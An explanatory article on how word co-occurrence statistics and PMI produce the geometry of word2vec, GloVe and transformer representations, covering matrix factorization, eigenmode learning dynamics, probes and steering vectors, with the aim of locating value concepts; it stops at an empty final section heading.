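# How word co-occurrence shapes the geometry of language model representations, and what this means for finding value concepts

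## Words as vectors and the question of where their geometry comes from

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. To compute with a word, it first turns the word into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. After training, the positions of these points reflect the words' meanings, often in regular patterns. The step from "man" to "woman" is nearly parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", and the twelve months lie in a ring in calendar order. These patterns emerge during training without being programmed in, and one explanation is that they come from how often each pair of words appears close together in the text.

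Since 2014, researchers have turned that explanation into theorems, mostly about simple models that give every word one fixed vector. Large language models are more complicated, and how much of the theory holds for them matters to anyone hoping to find where they represent a concept like harmful, honest or cruel.

### The distributional hypothesis

The idea comes from linguistics. In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that one could work out from texts alone that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" mean the same thing and "lawyer" something else. As *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) retells the example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost all the same contexts, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some. Harris's general rule was that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote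 in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". His example was "ass", which habitually appears with "you silly" and "don't be such a". He also gave examples for the names of months, including "April showers" and "March hare".

Harris and Firth shared the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which linguists now call the distributional hypothesis, but they meant different things by "context". Harris wanted a self-contained mathematics of linguistic forms. Firth treated words as one part of a social situation that also included people, objects and actions, and he complained of "the piling-up of trivialities to be treated statistically". A model that learns from text alone is much closer to Harris's programme than to Firth's.

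The hypothesis also has two directions, which *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020) separates and Harris did not. Similar meaning may lead to similar contexts, or similar contexts may indicate similar meaning. Inferring meaning from a corpus relies on the second, which is less reliable because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" fit into most of the same sentences. In *The distributional hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) concedes that simple distributional models cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, but replies that they measure a broad kind of similarity that people also judge quickly and consistently. That is a fair defence for building a thesaurus, but a weaker one when the aim is to separate "kind" from "cruel".

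### From counts to coordinates

To apply the distributional hypothesis computationally, one slides a window along a corpus and counts how often each pair of words falls inside it. Singh (2024, *Natural Language Processing*), for example, uses a window of four words to either side. The counts form a square table with a row and a column for every word. Dividing each count by the total gives P(i,j), the co-occurrence probability of words i and j. Each row of the table is a vector, and *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) restates the hypothesis as the claim that words with similar rows tend to have similar meanings.

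Sahlgren's analysis shows that such a table holds two kinds of relation between words. A single cell records that two words appear together, like "wolf" and "hungry". Comparing two rows identifies words that could replace each other, like "hungry" and "thirsty", even if they never appear together.

One way to compare two rows is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. In an invented example with only two neighbours, "eyes" and "court", the counts are (3, 1) for "oculist", (6, 2) for "eye-doctor" and (10, 30) for the much more common word "lawyer". The dot product of "oculist" with "eye-doctor" is 3×6 + 1×2 = 20, and with "lawyer" it is 3×10 + 1×30 = 60. This makes "oculist" seem closer to "lawyer", but only because "lawyer" has a longer vector. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between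 them. It is 1 for "oculist" and "eye-doctor", whose vectors point the same way, and 0.6 for "oculist" and "lawyer".

Word frequency distorts the cells as well as the rows, so the theory mostly uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)), or a close variant. PMI is zero when two words co-occur as often as they would by chance.

A word embedding compresses such a row into one fixed vector per word. The two best-known programs for producing embeddings are word2vec and GloVe. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses GloVe vectors that cover 400,000 words, with 300 numbers for each word. The central question of the theory is what survives the compression, and the answer involves eigenvectors.

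An eigenvector of a table is a pattern of numbers that is only scaled when multiplied by the table, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For example, suppose the words "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" each have an association score of 3 with themselves, 2 with the other word in the same category (animal or vehicle), and 1 with each of the remaining two. Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for "cat" and (3, 3, −3, −3) for all four words, which is three times the original pattern. The contrast between animals and vehicles is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The contrast between "cat" and "dog", (1, −1, 0, 0), and the one between "car" and "bus", (0, 0, 1, −1), both have eigenvalue 1. The uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 7.

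If this table is the Gram matrix of the embeddings, meaning that it contains the dot products between all pairs of vectors, then it determines their positions up to rotation and reflection. Each eigenvector, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the words' coordinates along one axis. On the animal–vehicle axis, "cat" and "dog" are both at about +0.87, while "car" and "bus" are at about −0.87. A separate, weaker axis distinguishes "cat" (+0.71) from "dog" (−0.71).

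These axes are also the principal components of the four points, which are the perpendicular directions along which the points spread out most from their average, in order of spread. Subtracting the average removes the uniform pattern, which places all four words at the same spot. An eigenvector of a co-occurrence table together with its eigenvalue is called an eigenmode. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that word2vec-like models learn the top eigenmodes of a normalised co-occurrence table, one per principal component. A model with room for only two modes would keep the uniform pattern and the animal–vehicle contrast, so it would put "cat" and "dog" at the same point.

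This picture also gives a mechanism for the distributional hypothesis. A word's entry in an eigenvector equals the word's row times the eigenvector, divided by the eigenvalue. Two words with identical rows therefore have identical entries in every eigenvector the model keeps, and so identical embeddings.

### What a transformer adds

A word embedding gives "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit" (Barenholtz's example). A transformer, the network design behind current large language models, also starts with one fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), but its layers then revise the vector at every position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and it depends on the context as well as the word.

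At the top of the stack the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. Each token y in the vocabulary has a second vector for this purpose, its unembedding vector u(y). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule compactly. If h(x) is the final hidden state for context x, then

P(y | x) ∝ exp( h(x) · u(y) ).

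The dot product in the exponent is the token's logit. If the logit of "king" is one unit above that of "queen", the model gives "king" about 2.7 times the probability. Training on a huge corpus adjusts all the vectors and layers to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. This process does not involve building a table of word pairs, so theorems about word2vec do not automatically apply.

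Park and colleagues point out that if we stretch or shear all the unembedding vectors and apply the compensating transformation to the final hidden states, the formula gives the same predictions. The training objective therefore does not by itself fix the angle between two unembedding vectors. A claim that two concepts are at right angles depends on how we choose to measure angles, and we have to justify that choice.

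### Patterns, probes and steering

Five patterns recur in both kinds of model, and the theory has to account for all of them.

- Parallel differences: pairs of words that differ in one attribute, such as a country and its capital, differ by roughly the same vector.
- Circles: days of the week, months and hues lie on closed loops.
- Timelines: years of history lie in order along a single curve, which ripples through several dimensions.
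- Maps: a linear formula applied to the vectors of place names recovers rough latitudes and longitudes.
- Trees: the vectors of category words reflect the branching of kinds into narrower kinds, a pattern that *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives from the tendency of words close together in the tree to co-occur more.

The list is still growing. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives a sphere for the names of celestial objects.

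Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, usually group such findings under the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions or linear subspaces. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found two papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial fraction of the work they classify assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. They distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The circles count against the strong form, since no single direction captures a month. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, treat planes as linear representations too, and the circles are compatible with that version because a circle fits in a plane.

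One of the two main practical tools is the probe, a simple model, usually linear, fitted to read an attribute from hidden states. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), by Gurnee and Tegmark, is the standard example. They ran thousands of names through the Llama-2 models and saved the hidden state at the last token of each name. They then fitted a weight for each coordinate of the hidden state so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the true latitude, longitude or date, with a penalty on large weights, and tested the same weights on names left out of the fitting. The choice of attribute matters a good deal. Lee and colleagues report that in a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%.

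Steering instead adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, to change its output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) bases this practice on the linear representation hypothesis, because adding a vector can cleanly control a concept only if the concept lies along a direction.

Yao and colleagues show that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. If we double the first coordinate of every hidden state, we must double the steering vector's first entry to keep its effect the same, but halve the probe's first weight to keep its reading the same. Converting one into the other requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles, the same choice that the prediction formula left open. A good probe for "harmful" therefore does not automatically give us a good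 steering vector for it.

### What a theory of origins is for

Asking where this geometry comes from is useful because a theory based on word statistics can predict a shape before anyone has looked for it. Karkada and colleagues predicted from co-occurrence alone that year words, plotted on any two principal components, would trace looping figures called Lissajous curves. They then found these curves in trained embeddings.

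The other use is as a baseline. If counts of word pairs are enough to produce a pattern, finding it in a large model is weak evidence that the model has built anything more elaborate. Barenholtz reran several well-known probing studies with fixed word vectors in place of hidden states, averaging the vectors of the words in each name or sentence. For Gurnee and Tegmark's places, the averages accounted for 50–59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 88–91% for Llama-2. A direction built from fixed vectors ranked a sentence describing pain above a matched control 85–88% of the time, compared with 91–100% for 25 language models and 50% for guessing.

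The language models do better, but by a much smaller margin than the original results would suggest without a baseline. For places, most of that margin comes from getting the country right, which richer word associations might also achieve. The comparison shows only that a successful probe cannot settle whether language models have a map of the world, and Barenholtz does not conclude that they lack one.

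Part of the trouble is that "why does the model have this geometry?" runs together three questions.

Why the pattern is in the data is a question about text and the people who write it. For the months, Karkada and colleagues answer that how often two months co-occur, beyond what their individual frequencies would predict, depends only on the interval between them. One can check this in a corpus without training a model.

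*Why does training find it?* A corpus contains far more regularities than any model stores. In the four-word example, "cat" and "dog" differed in the table, but a two-dimensional embedding lost that difference. To answer this question, we have to identify which regularities a given training procedure picks up, which is much harder for a transformer than for word2vec.

A model could use a ring of months in its hidden states to work out which month comes five months after November, but the ring could also be a by-product of word statistics that plays no part in the answer. Probes cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they only show that the information is available to whoever fits the probe. Testing whether the model uses the ring requires changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes as the geometry predicts.

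## How word2vec and GloVe factorize a table of word associations

Today's word embeddings descend from latent semantic analysis, a method for searching document collections. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (1990), Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues made a table with a row for each term and a column for each document, then compressed it to about 100 dimensions using singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD breaks any table into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and keeping only the strongest patterns compresses the table.

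For the "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" table, the patterns are the eigenvectors. Adding the two strongest gives 2.5 in every cell that pairs words from the same category, where the table had 3s and 2s, and exactly 1 in every cell that pairs words from different categories. No other sum of two patterns has a smaller total squared error.

A table's rank is the number of patterns needed to rebuild it exactly. If d patterns are enough, we can give each row and each column a vector of d numbers so that every cell is the dot product of its row's vector and its column's vector. Finding these vectors is called factorizing the table.

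Word2vec goes through a corpus and adjusts its vectors slightly at every pair of neighbouring words, without building a table. This is fast enough to process more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that these adjustments nevertheless move the vectors toward a factorization of a table of pointwise mutual information.

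### The skip-gram loss

Word2vec's main training method, skip-gram, gives every word two vectors. It uses w(i) when word i is at the centre of the window and c(j) when word j is one of the neighbours. Users normally keep only the w vectors.

In the original version, the probability of neighbour j given centre word i is proportional to exp(w(i) · c(j)), much like a transformer's prediction formula. Turning these scores into probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can run to millions of words, at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced this with an easier task called negative sampling, in which the model only has to tell real neighbours from random words. For each real pair (i, j), the program draws k random words n₁, …, nₖ and adjusts the vectors to increase

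log σ(w(i) · c(j)) + log σ(−w(i) · c(n₁)) + … + log σ(−w(i) · c(nₖ)).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a dot product into the model's probability that a pair is real. The first term is larger when the model gives the real pair a high probability, and the other terms are larger when it gives the random pairs low probabilities. The skip-gram loss is the negative of this expression, summed over the corpus. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 random words per real pair for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

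"Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality" introduced negative sampling, the training method commonly used in word2vec. The paper describes it as a simplification of an existing statistical method, noise contrastive estimation, made because the goal was good vectors and accurate probabilities were not needed. The vectors were good, but it was unclear what their dot products measured.

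### The best dot product for one pair

Levy and Goldberg answered this by collecting all the terms of the objective that involve one particular pair. Suppose the corpus yields N pairs in total. Then (i, j) turns up as a real pair N·P(i,j) times. Word i is at the centre N·P(i) times, and each time the program draws k random words, each of which is j with probability P(j). So (i, j) also turns up as a random pair about k·N·P(i)P(j) times. If x stands for the dot product w(i) · c(j), and we divide by N, the pair contributes

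P(i,j) log σ(x) + k P(i)P(j) log σ(−x).

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x). At the maximum the two contributions cancel:

P(i,j) σ(−x) = k P(i)P(j) σ(x).

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives eˣ = P(i,j) / (k P(i)P(j)), and taking logarithms,

x = PMI(i,j) − log k.

If two words with P(i) = 0.01 and P(j) = 0.02 were independent, P(i,j) would be 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If P(i,j) is actually 0.001, they co-occur five times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 5 = 1.61. The best dot product is then 1.61 with k = 1 and 1.61 − log 5 = 0 with k = 5.

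Counting shows why. This pair occurs 1,000 times in a million real pairs. With k = 1, it also occurs about 200 times as a random pair, so the probability that a given occurrence is real is 1,000/1,200, or 83%, which is σ(1.61). With k = 5, it occurs about 1,000 times as a random pair, so the probability falls to 50%, which is σ(0).

Changing k therefore shifts every cell of the table by the same amount. The difference between two words' rows stays the same, so k does not affect which words have similar rows in the ideal table.

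The real program differs from the derivation in how it draws random words. Mikolov and colleagues got better vectors by drawing them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, which picks rare words more often than their raw frequency would. The same argument works with this adjusted probability in place of P(j).

### GloVe's bias terms

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from a table of counts. Writing N(i,j) for the number of times words i and j co-occur, they look for vectors and bias terms (one extra number b for each word and each context) such that

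w(i) · c(j) + b(i) + b(j) ≈ log N(i,j).

They minimise the squared error, with more weight on frequent pairs up to a cap at 100 co-occurrences. The target is a log count, which looks different from PMI. But if N(i) is the number of pairs with i at the centre and N(j) the number with j as the neighbour, the definition of PMI rearranges to

log N(i,j) = PMI(i,j) + log(N(i)/√N) + log(N(j)/√N).

The last two terms each depend on a single word, so the biases can absorb them and leave PMI for the dot product. The pair from before occurs 1,000 times in a million pairs, so its log count is log 1,000 = 6.91. Subtracting the two frequency terms, log 10 = 2.30 and log 20 = 3.00, leaves a PMI of 1.61.

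GloVe's loss does not force the biases to take these values. However, Kenyon-Dean (2019), in *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form*, trained GloVe and found its biases very close to log(N(i)/√N) after ten passes through the data. According to *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019), this happens because the PMI values of co-occurring pairs are centred near zero, so the frequency terms account for almost all of the offset that the biases have to fit. GloVe's link to PMI therefore depends partly on the statistics of natural text, whereas skip-gram's follows from its loss.

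The two methods also treat empty cells differently. GloVe trains only on pairs with a count above zero and skips the other 75–95% of the table. *Swivel* (Shazeer, Doherty and colleagues, 2016) points out that GloVe is therefore not penalized for giving a high dot product to two words that never occur together. Skip-gram is penalized for this because its random draws include such pairs.

### Too few dimensions

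Levy and Goldberg's derivation assumes that training can set every cell independently, which is possible only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the table's rank. Their experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table has about 36 billion cells. Word and context vectors with 500 dimensions contain about 190 million numbers in total, which is too few for most cells to match their targets.

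Levy and Goldberg estimated that skip-gram gets closer to the best possible value of its objective as the number of dimensions grows. With k = 1, it fell short by 31% with 100 dimensions, 29% with 500 and 7% with 1,000.

Which cells come closest depends on how hard training pulls on each. Kenyon-Dean regroups the derivative for one pair into a form that makes this visible:

[P(i,j) + k P(i)P(j)] × [σ(PMI(i,j) − log k) − σ(x)].

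The first bracket is how often the pair turns up, whether as a real pair or a random one. The second is the gap between the ideal probability and the model's current one. Pairs of common words therefore influence training more, and the model fits them better by fitting rare ones worse. SVD gives every cell the same weight. Working out which low-rank table training settles on takes a separate theory, even when the weights are known.

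Having too few dimensions to reproduce the PMI table exactly can help, because an exact copy would include the table's noise. Counts from a finite corpus are noisy, and the noise distorts weak patterns most. In *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, Yin and Shen (2018) compare the Gram matrix of trained embeddings with the one a noise-free table would give. Too few dimensions discard real structure, while too many add patterns that are mostly sampling noise, so the best number lies in between. They also found that surplus dimensions do little harm to skip-gram and GloVe.

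### Pairs that never meet

If two words never co-occur in the corpus, P(i,j) is zero and their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, which no dot product of finite vectors can equal. Skip-gram can still train on such pairs because the gradient pushing their dot product down shrinks as the dot product falls. At −3, the model already gives the pair only a 5% chance of being real. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015), note that a dot product of −5 instead of minus infinity adds almost nothing to the loss. Factorizing the table directly, however, requires replacing the infinite cells with finite values.

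Simply putting zero in the empty cells creates an inconsistency. Two common words that met once, when chance predicts hundreds of meetings, get a strongly negative score, while two equally common words that never met get a zero and so look more closely associated. Positive PMI (PPMI) avoids this by replacing all negative values with zero as well:

PPMI(i,j) = max(PMI(i,j), 0).

Levy and Goldberg suggest an intuition for why this might be harmless. People readily associate "snow" with "Canada", but would struggle to list the words that do not go with "Canada", such as "desert". They also propose shifted PPMI, max(PMI(i,j) − log k, 0), which copies the effect of skip-gram's random draws. For the pair with a PMI of 1.61, shifted PPMI is 1.61 at k = 1 and zero at k = 5. It is also zero at k = 15, where skip-gram's target is −1.10.

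Swivel, a program by Shazeer and colleagues, keeps more of the information in the empty cells. It calculates the PMI that an unseen pair would have if it had occurred once, and penalises only dot products above that ceiling. Suppose a corpus has a million pairs, and two words with counts of 10,000 and 20,000 never co-occur. The ceiling is log(1/200) = −5.3, which pushes the model to give them a strongly negative dot product. For two words with counts of 100 each, the ceiling is log 100 = 4.6, which hardly constrains the model. This is sensible because two words that rare would probably not have co-occurred anyway. With the same corpus and vocabulary, Swivel outscored both skip-gram and GloVe on all eight word-similarity and analogy tests in the paper.

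Rare words cause a milder version of the same problem. A context that occurs only a handful of times gets a high PMI with any word it appears beside. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan reduce this effect the way word2vec does, by raising the context counts to the power 3/4 before computing PMI. In a made-up corpus with two contexts that occur 10,000 and 16 times, the adjusted counts are 1,000 and 8. The rare context's share rises about fivefold, from 0.16% to 0.79%, so its PMI with every word falls by 1.6, while the common context's PMI values barely change.

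PPMI works well in practice, but it discards all evidence that two words occur together less often than chance predicts. To test what that evidence contains, Salle and Villavicencio (2019), in *Why So Down?*, trained one set of embeddings using only the cells with positive PMI and another using only the remaining cells, with values below −2 raised to −2. They compared both with untrained random vectors.

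| Test | Positive cells only | Other cells only | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies about meaning | 56.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Which word a sentence contains | 74.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.2% | 89.6% | 55.2% |
| Top-level structure of a sentence | 34.6% | 34.7% | 5.0% |

Embeddings built only from the cells without positive PMI are nearly useless for meaning but almost as good for grammar as those built from the positive cells. Salle and Villavicencio attribute this to grammatical rules against certain word combinations. Past-tense verbs, for instance, seldom follow "could" or "is", whatever the verbs mean. However, on analogies about word forms, the embeddings built without the positive cells scored only 7%, against 50% for those built from the positive cells.

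Including the non-positive cells in training does matter. When Salle and Villavicencio trained on the whole table with negative values set to zero, the score on analogies about meaning rose from 56% to 80%. Restoring the negative values down to −2 left it at 80%. The model needs data on which words are not associated, but for meaning it gains little from data on how negative the association is. For a researcher interested in a contrast such as "kind" and "cruel", this suggests that most of the usable evidence is in the words that each one tends to appear with.

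### How much the algorithm matters

If skip-gram and the older counting methods work from the same table, they should perform about equally well. But in 2014 Marco Baroni and colleagues reported that word2vec consistently performed better. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan suspected that the comparison was unfair, because word2vec comes with well-chosen hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and the plain counting methods that Baroni and colleagues tested did not.

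To test this, they carried word2vec's settings over to the counting methods wherever possible. These included giving nearby words more weight, thinning out very frequent words, shifting PMI by log k and smoothing the context counts. They built 672 sets of word vectors from English Wikipedia and tuned each method on one half of every test before scoring it on the other half. With a window of two words to either side, the results included these:

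| Method | Word similarity | Similarity of rare words | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI table | 0.732 | 0.457 | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| PPMI compressed by SVD | 0.772 | 0.508 | 59.1% | 46.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.789 | 0.449 | 68.9% | 64.4% |
| GloVe | 0.720 | 0.389 | 66.6% | 59.1% |

The scores in the similarity columns are correlations with human ratings. No method scores best on every test. Skip-gram's average over the six similarity tests was never more than 1.7 points above SVD's, and it was slightly lower with windows of two or five words. But choosing the best settings raised scores by more than 6 points on average and by as much as 15.7. On three of the six tests, tuning over a wider range of settings helped more than training on a corpus seven times larger.

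This is good evidence for the factorization account, except that skip-gram keeps a clear lead on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy, Goldberg and Dagan suggest this may be because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs, which include function words like "the" and "had", or because it retains the negative associations that PPMI deletes. Salle and Villavicencio's results favour the weighting explanation, since restoring the negative values in their weighted factorization raised its score on a similar set of analogies only from 62% to 65%.

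The study also poses a problem for any theory that derives geometry from a corpus's co-occurrence statistics, because a corpus has no single set of them. Window size, thinning and smoothing all change the table before learning starts. Smoothing the context counts alone raised PPMI's best score on grammatical analogies from 44% to 54%. Anyone making a prediction about embeddings therefore has to specify which table they are using.

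After SVD, one can put the full strength of each pattern into the word vectors, or divide it equally between the word and context vectors by taking square roots. This choice changes the geometry of the word vectors, but the word and context vectors still multiply out to exactly the same table. With a window of two words and otherwise plain settings, the average similarity score was 0.551 with full strength in the word vectors and 0.611 with the equal split. With a window of ten, the gap was wider, at 0.484 against 0.567.

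The difference arises because the target PMI(i,j) − log k constrains only the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, while similarity tests compare word vectors with each other. As with a transformer's unembedding vectors, stretching the word vectors in one direction changes the angles between them, but the table stays the same if the context vectors shrink to compensate. Levy and Goldberg acknowledged in 2014 that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words high dot products with each other. Such a proof would have to show how training divides each pattern's strength between the two sets of vectors.

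## Which directions training learns, and in what order

With a few hundred dimensions, word2vec can only approximate the PMI table, and Levy and Goldberg's result leaves open which approximation it learns. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered this question by replacing the skip-gram loss with a similar one they could solve exactly, then confirming that real word2vec behaves in nearly the same way.

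### A loss with an exact solution

Let x be the dot product of two words' vectors. With one random word per real pair (k = 1), each real occurrence of the pair adds log(1 + e⁻ˣ) to the skip-gram loss, and each random occurrence adds log(1 + eˣ). Near x = 0 both curves are close to parabolas:

log(1 + e⁻ˣ) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

log(1 + eˣ) ≈ log 2 + x/2 + x²/8.

When the dot product x is 1, the parabola is close to the true loss for a real occurrence (0.318 versus 0.313), but at x = 5 it is far too high (1.32 versus 0.007). The true loss keeps falling as x grows, whereas the parabola reaches its minimum at x = 2 and then rises.

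Now write P for P(i,j) and Q for P(i)P(j), the rate at which the pair would co-occur by chance. If we drop the constants and double everything, the pair's total contribution is

P(x²/4 − x) + Q(x²/4 + x) = (P + Q)x²/4 − (P − Q)x.

Completing the square gives

(P + Q)/4 × (x − M*)² + constant, with M* = 2(P − Q)/(P + Q).

So the best dot product for the pair is M*, the pair's entry in the relative co-occurrence matrix. Dividing the numerator and denominator of M* by Q gives 2(y − 1)/(y + 1), where y = P/Q and log y is the PMI.

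| Ratio y | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never co-occur) | −∞ | −2 |
| 1/5 | −1.61 | −1.33 |
| 1 (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 1.96 |

PMI and M* nearly coincide for pairs that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, since PMI = M* + M*³/12 + … has no squared term. They differ at the extremes, where M* stays between −2 and 2. Least squares gives the most weight to the largest errors, so factorizing a PMI table uses much of the limited capacity to fit the huge negative values of pairs that rarely co-occur. No entry of M* can dominate the fit in this way, and pairs that never co-occur have a finite target without any special handling.

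The factor (P + Q)/4 is still in the way. It gives more weight to pairs of common words, and finding the best low-rank approximation under arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Karkada, Simon and colleagues therefore multiply both kinds of cost for each pair by 1/(P + Q). This leaves M* unchanged but makes every cell count equally. They also tie the weights, meaning that each word has one vector instead of separate word and context vectors. Apart from a constant, the loss is then proportional to

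the sum over all pairs of (w(i) · w(j) − M*(i,j))².

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, embeddings with d dimensions reach the minimum when they keep the d eigenmodes of M* with the largest eigenvalues, provided these are not negative. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives the words' coordinates on one axis, so anyone with the corpus counts can compute the embeddings without training a model.

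### Strong modes first

The solvable loss also describes the route that training takes. Let a be the strength of one mode in the embeddings, which starts at a small value s² and ends at the eigenvalue λ. If training takes very small steps, and the vectors start out lined up with the eigenvectors, each mode evolves independently according to

da/dt = a(λ − a).

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population growing in a limited habitat. While a is small it grows exponentially at rate λ, and it levels off as it approaches λ. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

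a(t) = s²λe^(λt) / (λ + s²(e^(λt) − 1)),

which reaches half its final height at about

τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/s²).

If two modes have eigenvalues 10 and 2 and both start at s² = 0.0001, the first reaches half strength at time ln(100,000)/10 ≈ 1.2 and the second at ln(20,000)/2 ≈ 5.0. At time 2, the first mode is almost fully learned, while the second has only reached s² ≈ 0.005. The model therefore has one learned dimension, and its loss stays nearly flat, until the second mode starts to grow quickly. With more modes, the loss falls in steps, and the cloud of word vectors expands from a point into a line, then a plane, and so on.

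In the four-word example with "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus", the contrast between animals and vehicles had eigenvalue 3 and the contrast between "cat" and "dog" had eigenvalue 1. If both contrasts started at the same strength, the model would half-learn the first at time 3.4 and the second at time 9.2. If training stopped at time 5, "cat" and "dog" would have almost the same representation, much as they would in a model with too few dimensions.

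Real training starts from random vectors, which are not aligned with the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues argue that if these vectors start short enough, they turn toward the top eigenvectors while still tiny and then grow according to the formula. Their argument drops some terms that shrink with the starting size, and they leave a full proof for later work. Related theorems support the argument but don't fully cover this case. *Behind the Scenes of Gradient Descent* (2022) proves that gradient descent from a small random start learns larger eigenvalues before smaller ones when the target has low rank. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) solves a version of the problem, but its proof would need significant changes when there are fewer dimensions than rows in the table, which is always the case for word embeddings.

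How short the starting vectors must be to keep modes from mixing depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. As a stronger mode with eigenvalue λ₁ and a weaker one with eigenvalue λ₂ grow, their mixing peaks at a size that scales as (s²)^(1 − λ₂/λ₁). With s² = 0.0001, this expression is about 0.0006 for eigenvalues of 10 and 2, but about 0.4 for eigenvalues of 10 and 9. Modes of similar strength can therefore be learned together and mixed, in which case the plane they span is safer to interpret than either axis.

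### The test on Wikipedia

Karkada, Simon and colleagues compared the solvable model with word2vec by training both on 2 billion words from the longer articles of English Wikipedia. They used a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words, 200 dimensions and a context of 32 words. They also factorized M*, positive PMI and plain PMI directly. They tested the resulting vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to …", completed by adding and subtracting vectors, and on two word-similarity tests, MEN and WordSim353, scored by correlation with human ratings.

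| Embeddings | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Solvable model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, factorized directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Positive PMI, factorized directly | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI, factorized directly | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Factorizing M* comes within two points of word2vec on analogies, and for this vocabulary it takes about 10 minutes on a home computer, compared with 75 minutes to train word2vec. Plain PMI fails badly, as expected from the argument about unbounded cells. Positive PMI does as well as the others on similarity and falls behind only on analogies. Some of its 17-point deficit may come from the choice of settings, because when Levy, Goldberg and Dagan tuned every method, compressed positive PMI trailed skip-gram by about 10 points on mixed analogies.

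The modes themselves are stronger evidence than benchmark scores, which could agree even if the models had learned different things. Word2vec's modes closely match those of the solvable model, and match those of positive PMI less closely. In both word2vec and the solvable model, the words nearest the first principal component are names such as "jones", "scott" and "david". The second has "government" and "council", and the third has "adjacent", "located" and "road". These components correspond to biography, government and geography, three common subjects on Wikipedia. The order can shift slightly, as word2vec's eleventh component, about warfare, matches the solvable model's tenth.

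Later components are harder to interpret. The words nearest word2vec's hundredth component include "northern", "worker", "ireland" and "oak", and those nearest the solvable model's include "doctor", "disc" and "oregon". The theory ranks components by how much of the co-occurrence table they explain, and it doesn't require them to match ideas that people have words for.

Both models also learned the directions in the same order. Names such as "bobby" and "kevin" separated early from words such as "processes" and "mechanism". Later, "moral", "religion" and "belief" formed a group apart from "meters" and "southwest". This group also contains "scholars" and "democracy", so it seems to reflect a subject that articles cover. From such a direction we can learn which words belong to discussions of morality, but not which conduct their writers approve of.

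### A concept as a few modes plus noise

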